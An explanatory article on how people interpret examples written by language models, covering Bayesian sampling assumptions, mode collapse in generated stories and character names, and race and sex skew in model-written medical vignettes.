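# Whether users take examples written by language models as typical

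## How an example changes a belief

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on these models, and people often ask them for examples, such as a patient for a nursing class, a customer for a business plan, or a character for a story. Related programs produce pictures on request. Computer scientists and psychologists have begun to study how well such examples match the world and what people believe after seeing them.

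A children's author types "Give me an example of a fisherman", and a language model describes an old man with a white beard, a woollen jumper and a pipe, alone in a small wooden boat. Such men exist, so nothing in the answer is false, but the author may conclude that most fishermen have beards, or that fishermen are all much alike.

Three claims are easily confused here. The first is that the examples are skewed. For example, fishermen in the models' answers are bearded old men more often than real fishermen are. The second is that seeing these examples changes people's beliefs. The third explains why their beliefs change. For example, people may treat the old man as a fair sample of fishermen, or they may assume somebody chose him because he was typical.

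Each claim needs its own evidence. To show skew, a researcher can count features in a model's answers and compare the counts with statistics about real fishermen, without testing any readers. To show that beliefs move, the researcher must compare people who saw the examples with people who did not. The reason beliefs move is the hardest to establish, because a vivid old man with a pipe might be the first thing that comes to mind when someone asks for an estimate, however the reader thinks he was picked. Distinguishing this from readers taking him as typical requires an experiment that keeps the examples fixed and changes what people believe about how the examples were picked.

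### Some definitions

The fisherman example can also illustrate the definitions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of fishermen have beards, 25% are over sixty and 5% smoke a pipe.

The *category* is the set of things that an example is an example of, here all fishermen. The *base rate* of a feature is the share of the category that actually has it, so the base rate of beards is 40%. A *representative set* of examples has features in about the same proportions as the category. A representative set of ten fishermen would include four with beards, two or three over sixty, and probably none who smokes a pipe.

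A *prototype* is a single case that has the features most associated with its category. The old man in the boat is a prototype, but fishermen like him are rare. Only one fisherman in 200 would be over sixty with a beard and a pipe if those three features were unrelated. He is also a *stereotyped example*, one built from features that people associate with a group, whether or not those features are common in it.

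*Skew* is the difference between a feature's share among a model's examples and its base rate. If 40% of real fishermen have beards and 90% of a model's fishermen do, the skew is 50 percentage points. *Homogeneity* is how much the examples resemble one another, regardless of their accuracy. Examples can be homogeneous even when a particular feature has no skew. For instance, a model could give beards to exactly 40% of its fishermen but name them all Jack and describe the same boat each time.

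A single example can never be representative in this sense, because one man either has a beard or doesn't, so he can't reflect a 40% rate of beards. Skew only shows up over many answers, and most users see one or two.

### Where a model's fisherman comes from

A survey company could pick a fisherman at random from a register of licence holders, and the pick would be a draw from the population. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks words accordingly, so its fisherman is a draw from its own output distribution, which is all the answers it could give, weighted by their probabilities. That distribution need not match any population, or even what the model can correctly report about one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a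 random whole number between 1 and 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they asked for one of two answers with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, they got A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, they got B every time. The model could still describe the 70/30 split correctly. In all three families of open models they compared, the problem was worse after post-training, the later stages in which developers tune a model on example answers and on ratings of its answers.

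Asking a model the same question repeatedly is not like asking many different people. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, but this does little when one answer already has nearly all the probability. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model's ratings barely changed on a subset of test items across temperatures from 0 to 2. It distinguishes variation between people, which reflects real differences between them, from variation between runs of one model, which is noise around a single judgement. In a replication of a shopping survey in *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models also did not reproduce the spread of human answers, though they recovered which combinations of brand and promotion people found more attractive.

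*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' samples shift away from what is statistically likely and towards an ideal value. If that holds for fishermen, a model may produce the old man in the boat partly because he fits an idea of what a fisherman ought to be.

### Learning from examples by Bayes' rule

What should a reader conclude from an example? Psychologists who study this usually start from Bayes' rule, which in its short form reads

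P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h).

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the world and *d* is the data, meaning the examples. The prior, P(h), is how strongly the reader believed the hypothesis before seeing the examples. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of seeing those examples if the hypothesis were true. The new belief is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to 1.

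Nobody can work out the likelihood of a set of examples without some idea of how they were picked. A reader therefore needs a *selection assumption*, which is what the reader supposes, knowingly or not, about how the examples were picked. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three such assumptions in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*: weak, strong and pedagogical sampling.

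A puzzle shows how they differ. A visitor to a harbour wants to know which lengths of fish people may keep under the local rules. She has two hypotheses, which she finds equally plausible. The narrow one is 40 to 59 cm, which covers 20 lengths in whole centimetres. The wide one is 40 to 89 cm, which covers 50.

Under *weak sampling*, somebody picks a fish without regard to the rule and is then told whether it is legal. The visitor pulls a fish out of the sea at random. It measures 45 cm, and the harbour master says she may keep it. He would have said yes under either hypothesis, so she has learned nothing about which is right. A hundred more fish between 40 and 59 cm would leave her at even odds. To find out, she would need a longer fish, such as one of 75 cm that he told her to throw back.

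Under *strong sampling*, somebody draws the example at random from the members of the category. Suppose the visitor now takes a fish from a crate of legal ones, in which every allowed length is equally common. The chance of drawing a 45 cm fish is 1 in 20 if the narrow hypothesis is true and 1 in 50 if the wide one is, so drawing one raises the odds of the narrow hypothesis by a factor of 2.5. This is the *size principle*: a hypothesis that covers *n* cases gives each example a probability of 1/*n*, so every example that fits favours the hypotheses that cover fewer cases. These factors multiply, so three fish of 44, 51 and 57 cm favour the narrow hypothesis by 2.5³, or about 16 to 1, and raise the visitor's confidence in it from 50% to 94%. After six such fish, the odds are 244 to 1. If the rules allowed fish of up to 89 cm, it would be an odd coincidence that none of the six was longer than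 59 cm.

So a run of similar examples narrows a reader's belief if the reader assumes strong sampling, but leaves it unchanged if the reader assumes weak sampling. We call assuming strong sampling the *random-draw assumption*. When a model's answers are all alike, whether readers make this assumption greatly affects how much those answers narrow their beliefs.

Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the random draw was made explicit than when the sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they did not follow it consistently. The arithmetic is best used to work out what belief a selection assumption would justify. Experiments are needed to show whether a given reader forms that belief.

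Under *pedagogical sampling*, a knowledgeable and helpful person picks examples that will lead the learner to the right answer. In the harbour, this person would hold up one fish of 40 cm and one of 59 cm. A visitor who knew the fish were chosen this way could take those lengths as the two ends of the range, but would learn the ends only slowly from a crate of random fish. The *teacher assumption* is the assumption that the examples come from such a person.

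Shafto and colleagues express this as a formula. The probability that a teacher picks examples *d* to teach hypothesis *h* is proportional to P(h | d)^α, where P(h | d) is the learner's belief in *h* after seeing *d*, and α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful set. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. As α grows, the teacher comes to pick only the most helpful set. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout.

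Their simplest worked case concerns segments of a line. For one segment, three sets of labelled points fit the truth. Two of the sets leave the learner split 50/50 between the right segment and a wrong one, and the third leaves no doubt. A random source would pick each set a third of the time, but the teacher picks the decisive set with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or one half. The learner can work this out too and so interprets all three sets differently, which changes what the teacher should pick. Shafto and colleagues repeat these two steps until the probabilities stop changing. They claim only that people's choices come out close to the results, not that people do these calculations in their heads. In their experiments, learners drew tighter conclusions from examples when they believed that a teacher had picked them.

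### Six bearded men

The harbour puzzle was about which cases a rule allows. With language models, the question is more often about a share, such as the share of fishermen who have beards. The same reasoning applies, with each possible share as a hypothesis. The following illustration uses made-up inputs.

A viewer sees six pictures of fishermen from a coast she has never visited, and all six have beards. Before seeing them, she had no firm view about *p*, the share of men there who have beards. Her prior is Beta(2,2), which has a single peak at its mean of 0.50 and falls to zero at both ends. Someone who initially thought every value of *p* equally likely would hold this belief after seeing one bearded man and one clean-shaven man.

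Suppose first that she thinks the source always shows the most common kind of man. If she sees six bearded men, she learns only that most men have beards. She rules out every value of *p* below one half and keeps the rest of her prior as it was. The mean of what remains is 0.69.

If she thinks instead that the pictures are random draws, each one shows a bearded man with probability *p*, and six in a row have probability *p*⁶. Seeing six in a row therefore makes high values of *p* much more likely in her view. Her belief becomes Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 0.80.

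Or she may think that a teacher picked the six to match the true share as closely as six pictures allow. (This simplified teacher has only that aim.) Such a teacher would have shown five bearded men and one clean-shaven man if that had been nearer the truth. Six out of six therefore means that *p* is closer to 6/6 than to 5/6, so *p* must be above 11/12. The mean of her prior over that range is about 0.94.

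It is also possible that the source shows bearded fishermen whatever the truth is. The pictures would then give her no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 0.50.

The table also shows what her estimate would be if she had seen only one picture. For six pictures, it shows how likely she should think it is that exactly one of two men picked at random from that coast has a beard. This probability is a simple measure of how varied she thinks the group is. It was 0.40 before she saw any pictures.

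| What the viewer supposes about the source | Estimated share after one picture | Estimated share after six | Chance that two men differ, after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows beards whatever the truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Always shows the commonest kind | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Draws at random | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Teacher who matches the share | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

With only one picture, the matching teacher does the same thing as a source that always shows the most common kind, because the best choice for a single picture is the majority kind. The two differ only when there are more pictures. If the source always shows the most common kind, the second to sixth pictures add no information, and a sixtieth wouldn't either. If the pictures were instead drawn at random, sixty bearded men would raise the estimate to 0.97.

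The last column matters for beliefs about how varied a group is. A viewer who learns from the six pictures which kind is in the majority learns nothing, on average, about how mixed the group is, because a coast where 70% have beards is as mixed as one where 30% do. Someone who takes the same pictures for random draws will come to see the men as more alike, and someone who thinks a matching teacher chose them will see the men as nearly uniform.

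GPT-4o's behaviour in the tests by Jang and colleagues looks most like the source that always shows the most common kind, because it gave A every time when told to give A 70% of the time. A user who asks such a model for a fisherman in each of six separate chats, and treats the answers as six draws, would arrive at an estimate of 0.80, when the evidence supports at most 0.69. Even 0.69 may be too high, because it assumes that the kind the model gives is the most common in the world. A model may answer 42 when asked for a number between 1 and 100, but 42 is not the most common number in that range.

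### What a teacher may be trying to do

The figure of 0.94 depends on the teacher trying to show the viewer the true share. Teachers often have other aims, and then a viewer who correctly believes that a teacher chose the examples can still misjudge the base rates.

A teacher may want to show the spread of a category. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students a pack of 27 cards, each with a line drawn on it. The lines ran from 8 to 22 mm, and most were near the middle. The students had to choose three cards to teach another person about the distribution of lengths, an instruction that should strongly favor a representative set. Nearly half picked one short line, one medium and one long, a mix that random choice would produce only about 18% of the time. This mix overrepresents short and long lines, which made up 44% of the pack but two of the three cards in the mix. The group was small and the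 material very abstract, but the choice makes sense because three medium lines would not have shown the range.

A teacher who wants to mark a category's limits chooses more extreme examples. In another experiment by Shafto and colleagues, people taught the position of a rectangle on a screen by clicking on points. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Ouyang and Frank (2017) found a similar pattern in *Pedagogical learning* when they asked 40 online workers to write strings of characters that would teach a friend a rule, such as "exactly five digits". Many of the strings were near misses. For example, a worker would write 12345 as a string that fits the rule and then 1234 as one that doesn't. The workers wrote about as many strings that broke the rule as strings that fitted it, so anyone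 who read those proportions as base rates would conclude that about half of all possible strings consist of five digits.

The best example sometimes depends on who is learning. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) describes a student who adds fractions correctly but multiplies them by the rule for addition, getting two fifths for one fifth times two fifths. That student needs to see a multiplication of fractions with equal denominators, while a student with the opposite confusion needs to see an addition. Each problem is useful because of the student's particular mistake, even though it isn't typical of arithmetic. Similarly, a teacher who thought a class pictured all fishermen as old men would show them a clean-shaven fisherman of twenty-five, and the class would be wrong to conclude that most fishermen are twenty-five.

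A teacher may also choose examples to help a learner tell fishermen from other men, and will then prefer clear cases to doubtful ones. Shafto and colleagues discuss an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues (1997) in which people taught a category of semicircles that were hard to tell apart at the margin. The teachers tended to choose examples well inside the category, which a learner was less likely to confuse with something else. A teacher who took this far enough would choose the prototype. But a feature can help a learner recognise members of a category without being common among them, as long as it is more common inside the category than outside it. If 30% of fishermen and 5% of other men had beards, a beard would be a useful sign of a fisherman, and a teacher could reasonably put one in every picture. A viewer who understood the six pictures in that way would learn that fishermen are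 more often bearded than other men, and could still believe that most fishermen shave.

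## The same names and settings in stories by different models

Fishermen, like the bearded old one in the earlier example, turn up unusually often in stories by language models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found the word "fisherman" about fifteen times as often in such stories as in recent novels, which was one of the smaller differences they reported.

They sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories.

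At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of these stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. Three of the words were first names: Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). The other six were jobs (clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), each of which appeared in 1.9% to 6.6% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

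Hamilton and Mimno picked these words because they were common. They had another model list the names, places and jobs in every story, kept the words that at least half of the four models used, and applied a statistical cut-off to find the most frequent. The 88.3% would therefore be more informative alongside a matching figure for human fiction, such as the share of novels that contain one of the eleven names, places and jobs that novelists use most. They don't give one, but they compare how often the same words occur in the models' stories and in human writing. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories (2,428 times per million words) as in a collection of 2,700 English-language novels from 2007 to 2021 (2.7 times per million).

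A count per million words can mislead because a story may repeat its hero's name in every paragraph, so it is better to count the stories that contain the word. Among 272,600 stories that people posted to a Reddit writing forum, 50 (0.02%) contained "Elias" and 235 (0.09%) contained "lighthouse". Those writers were responding to specific prompts, which probably made their stories more varied, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.09% and 51.2%.

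Lighthouses appear in stories by all four models, but each name appears mostly in one model's stories. "Elias" appears over 10,000 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's. "Mara" appears mainly in GPT's and "Elara" mainly in OLMo's. The stories were all in English, and the models were small, chosen to save money. Hamilton and Mimno say that larger models from the same families behave alike and that more complex prompts give similar results, but they don't report numbers for either claim.

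### Names across twenty models

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested more models and used more detailed prompts. Twenty models wrote stories in English, Spanish, French and German, and each story had to include five pictured or listed objects in a fixed order. The study produced 44,782 stories, including those from runs that tested ways of reducing repetition.

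Their main measure is the probability that two characters, picked at random from one model's stories, have the same name. If name *i* belongs to *cᵢ* of the *N* characters, this is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1).

The measure is the chance that two characters chosen at random share a name. If four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six all have different names, it is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 13%. When the models named characters freely, the average was 7.3%, the same as for a model that picked at random from about 14 equally likely names. The models' choices were less even than that, and on average a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

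Because governments register births, the researchers could compare the names in the stories with real name frequencies and measure skew as well as homogeneity. Leo is the most common name in both the models' French stories and the French register, but 16.6% of the characters have it, compared with 0.7% of the babies. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most common in the register. The comparison is rough, because the registers cover different periods and names that are common among newborns may not be common among adults, whom the stories can also depict. Each model also wrote only about 200 stories per condition, in a single run.

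Models can also repeat pairs of names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies 30 times each to invent an expert, and asked many of them another 30 times to invent a pair. When asked for one expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used "Elena Vasquez" in 66%. When asked for two, Claude Sonnet 4 often paired Elena Vasquez with a colleague called "Marcus Chen".

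Brzozowski and Chung say that names such as Vasquez and Chen appear together far more often than chance would predict. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the evidence is weak. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so if the names were unrelated, they would appear together in 18% of answers. They did so in 23%, a difference of one or two answers out of 30. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the published rates imply that the names appeared together in about 26 of 270 answers, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Newer versions used both names much less. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that Anthropic suppressed the names, though a change in training data could have had the same effect.

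The names also appear on websites as the names of supposedly real people. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes presents Dr Elena Vasquez and Dr Marcus Chen as its team and credits her with spending three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in central Africa. A clinic's site lists an Elena Vasquez among its staff, and the portraits are stock photographs. In the cases they describe, Brzozowski and Chung found nobody by that name working in that field at that institution.

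The researchers also found 1,655 papers from two nonexistent journals on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. They had searched for the journals' titles, not her name, so the search can't explain why she came first. Their web searches did use the names, so those results show that such pages exist but not what share of the web they make up. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez, and the researchers concede that some of the authors they count as invented may be real.

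### How mode collapse could arise

In *mode collapse*, a model keeps producing a few outputs when many would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three responses to a request for a story starting with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who rate models' answers. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on example answers. Next, raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much during this step.

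Suppose that raters like familiar text a little more than unfamiliar text of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α log *p*, where *p* is the base model's probability of giving that answer and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best the model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

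p^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The second factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so it cancels out when comparing them. Among these answers, training raises the original probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 1. Any preference for familiar answers makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already likely.

If a base model sets 60% of its stories by the sea and 40% in the mountains, and both kinds are equally good, then at a power of 3 the probabilities become proportional to 0.6³ and 0.4³, or 0.216 and 0.064, which is a split of 77 to 23. At a power of 5, the split is 88 to 12. The share of sea stories grows because raters preferred, among equally good stories, the ones the base model was more likely to write, even though they never said they wanted stories by the sea.

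The effect can be much larger when there are many alternatives, since a rare setting can become dominant if each of the others is rarer. If the base model set 4% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 96 other places, a lighthouse would be the setting of 40% of stories at a power of 3 and 91% at a power of 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters prefer typical answers, using 6,874 pairs from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other, as measured by a base model's probabilities, had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher score for helpfulness, which means it got the higher score about 59% of the time. In four other collections of preferences, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This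 test is weaker because it doesn't hold correctness constant and because GPT-4, not people, supplied the ratings in one of the collections.

So the preference seems to be real but modest. How much collapse it causes is less clear. The powers of 3 and 5 are illustrations. Putting the measured preference directly into the formula wouldn't give the true power, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the words of an answer, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

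Their own test of the training stages points to a second cause, supervised fine-tuning. They measured how different a model's poems were from one another at each stage, on a scale up to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of the variety before any rater's preferences were used, and training on preferences roughly halved what was left.

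Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, put more weight on the pursuit of accuracy. Developers often set the temperature below 1 to make answers more reliable. The arithmetic is the same as before, so a temperature of one third raises the probability of each possible next word to the power of 3. Many systems also discard unlikely words. These settings can't fully explain the repetition, though, because Brzozowski and Chung used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Gemini still came up with the name Aris Thorne almost every time.

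Xie and Xie also asked ChatGPT to predict the incomes of 6,041 Americans from a long-running survey. When it had only each person's age, race and gender, its predictions varied far less than the real incomes. Adding details such as occupation and past income restored some of the variation. The narrow spread wasn't necessarily a mistake, because good predictions should be similar for similar people. But it is a mistake when a user wants six examples of American incomes and gets six that are all close to the average.

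They call this loss of variation inevitable, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 most frequent names, overall repetition fell, but the models began repeating other names. One of Google's Gemma models called 44 characters Hemlock. This fits an account in which training sharpens the whole distribution of names, since removing the top few would promote the next ones down. The share of characters with names in the American register also fell, from 52% to 20% in the English stories.

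### Whether this explains Elias

If sharpening were the whole explanation, the favoured words should already have been the most likely ones. Hamilton and Mimno looked for these words in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives some of their counts per million words. The first column covers all four models, and the last two cover only OLMo's training data.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Stories in post-training data |
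|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

All five words are far more common in the models' stories than anywhere in the training data. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words, which Hamilton and Mimno give as 3.8%. The share rose from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, so the models can't just be reproducing the proportions in their training data.

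Rarity alone doesn't rule out sharpening, as the example with the 96 other places shows. The relative frequency of the words is harder to explain, because sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes which one is larger. "Mayor" is almost three times as frequent as "keeper" in OLMo's post-training stories and slightly more frequent in the pre-training fiction. Sharpening the frequencies in the table would have kept "mayor" ahead, but in the models' stories "keeper" is more than seven times as frequent as "mayor".

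A defender of the account could reply that these are the wrong frequencies, because the account depends on how likely a lighthouse keeper is when the request is simply "Write a story". Much of the post-training fiction is of another kind, such as fan fiction about cartoons and video games. In replies to bare requests, a lighthouse keeper may well have been the most likely character from the start. Hamilton and Mimno compared texts, not versions of the model, so their results don't answer this question. Researchers could test it by asking OLMo for stories after each stage of its training and noting when lighthouses appear.

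They suggest a different explanation, which they haven't tested. Many of the post-training stories contain adult material or copyrighted characters, and developers train models to avoid both. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper would be one of the safer stories left. In the formula, this would count as a difference in quality, which can make a rare answer overtake a common one.

Sharpening probably explains some of the similarity between the stories, but these data don't show that it explains why they are about lighthouses. The name Elias is common in Gemini's stories and nearly absent from Claude's, which is odd if every developer used similar preference data, as Hamilton and Mimno think likely. Only OLMo's data are public, so nobody outside the other three companies can check whether theirs are similar.

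### What readers might conclude

None of these studies asked readers what they believed, so what follows is about the mistakes that such stories make possible.

Repeated names and settings, such as Elias and lighthouses, can give readers a false idea of how varied stories are, or of how original a particular story is. They are unlikely to mislead readers about how many people live near lighthouses. A request for a story doesn't specify a population, so there is no correct share of lighthouses for a model to match. When models describe social groups in a similarly uniform way, readers can form false beliefs about a real population.

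If 30 pupils each asked one of these four models for one story without giving any details, about 15 would get a story set in a lighthouse. Each of them might think the setting unusual, and only the teacher who collected the homework would find out that it was common. A pupil who asked for six stories would notice that they were similar, but might conclude from six quiet tales about solitary craftsmen that most short stories are like that. That would be reasonable if the six were a random sample of all short stories, but they are evidence of what the model tends to write.

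Readers could misjudge how common a name is. Someone who has met several Elaras could reasonably suppose that the name is well established, but it is practically absent from the 2,700 novels. The invented experts could also mislead people about who exists. Someone who doubts that Dr Elena Vasquez is real may search for her, find her on several websites and take each one as further confirmation. If all of those sites got the name from the same model, they provide little more evidence than one site would. Such a reader doesn't know that a model was involved, so she has no reason to ask how it picks its examples.

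### When machine ideas add variety

One large experiment might seem to show that similar examples from a model don't narrow people's thinking at all. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle and a pair of trousers. For each object, participants read several example ideas, ranked them by creativity, and then wrote one of their own.

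In the control condition, all the examples came from people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. The human examples were the latest ideas from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed along a chain. The chain restarted after every 20 responses. The experiment produced 3,414 ideas.

Ideas from people who had seen many ChatGPT examples differed more from one another in meaning, as measured by a program, than ideas in the control condition. The effect was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. Seeing only a few ChatGPT examples had a much weaker effect, and only when they were unlabeled. No condition made the ideas more original on average.

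The control condition helps to explain this. Ideas there became more alike as each chain went on, because people were building on one another's suggestions. This convergence stopped when people saw many ChatGPT examples. ChatGPT had written its ideas without seeing the chain's earlier ones, so it brought in something from outside. Even if ChatGPT's ideas were rather similar to one another, they could still add something new as long as they differed from the group's earlier ideas.

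Studies in which people write with a model's help have often found the opposite. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites one in which stories became more alike and another in which essays did. Ashkinaze and colleagues think their result may differ because their participants only saw a model's ideas and didn't work with the model. Their study also used one task, one older model (GPT-3.5) and volunteers who were mostly interested in technology or creative work.

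The task itself matters more than any of these limits for the question of what people believe. The instructions asked for an idea that would strike people as "clever, unusual, interesting, uncommon, humorous, innovative, or different", so anyone who saw a tyre swing among the examples had a reason to write something else. Suppose a participant read six examples, four of them swings, and decided that nearly everybody thinks of a swing. Her belief about what people suggest would have become narrower, and she might have suggested a flower bed because of it.

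Variety in what people produce is therefore weak evidence of whether their beliefs have changed. To measure beliefs, Ashkinaze and colleagues would have had to ask a different question, such as how many people out of 100 would suggest a swing.

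## Example patients whose race and sex do not match the disease statistics

Medical teaching relies on vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, and some teachers now ask language models to write them. Researchers can measure how far the race and sex of a model's example patients differ from the published figures for each disease.

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) developed the method that later studies adopted. They wrote ten prompts asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe a patient with a given disease, including the patient's demographics. They ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 diseases, then compared the race and sex of the 1,000 patients per disease with US figures for that disease.

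For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, GPT-4 described a Black patient 966 times out of 1,000 and a Black woman 810 times. Women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but the model exaggerated the difference. It also exaggerated how much more common rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are in women. Where the vignettes gave a sex, 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, GPT-4 wrote about men much more often. Changing the model's temperature setting made little difference.

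### Results for newer models

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 vignettes for each of 18 conditions, for a total of 36,000 across both models. The prompts specified a US population.

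Docking and colleagues call skew "misrepresentation". The table gives the median skew across the 18 conditions, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. A plus sign means the model over-represented the group.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
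| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

For about half of the conditions, o3-mini's share of Black patients was at least 44 percentage points too high. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Sex was off by more than 20 points in 10 conditions with o3-mini and in 12 with DeepSeek-R1. All the racial distributions differed significantly from the real ones, but with 1,000 vignettes per condition even a gap of a few points would be statistically significant, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative.

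GPT-4 had passed the 20-point mark in 12 conditions for race and 12 for sex, and its median for Black patients was +15. The reasoning models therefore did worse on race and about the same on sex. The comparison is approximate because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning the model. The main difference they point to is that only their prompts specified the US. This probably matters little, because Zack and colleagues found that mentioning the US hardly changed GPT-4's patients.

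The wording of these vignettes varied considerably. On average, 35% of the distinct words in a pair of vignettes for the same condition appeared in both, and almost no pairs were near-duplicates. A teacher who skimmed a set for repetition, as one might with stories about Elias, could easily miss that nearly all the patients were of one race or sex.

Two other studies applied the same method to other models. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 2025) asked GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o for 1,000 patients with each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, 2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo, on three diseases and compared the patients with Chinese national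 surveys. The table shows some of the largest gaps.

| Disease | Model | Men among examples | Men among real patients | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% | Krieger and colleagues |
| Hypertension | GPT-4 | 88% | 49% | Krieger and colleagues |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | 61% | Krieger and colleagues |
| Hypertension | Ernie | 79% | 42% | Liu and colleagues |
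| Diabetes | Ernie | 81% | 52% | Liu and colleagues |

GPT-4 gave too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o did somewhat better, giving too many men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women in the other four, by an average of 17. Averaged over all 15 conditions, its skew is only about 9 points towards men, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a student learning about one disease sees the error for that disease, which averaged about 18 points.

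The Chinese models differed on other patient features. Ethnic minorities make up about 10% of people with hypertension in China, but 20% of Qwen's patients and none of Baichuan's. About 80% of real patients with hypertension have little education, compared with 91% of Ernie's and 18% of Qwen's. Students using different chatbots could therefore get conflicting impressions of who has high blood pressure.

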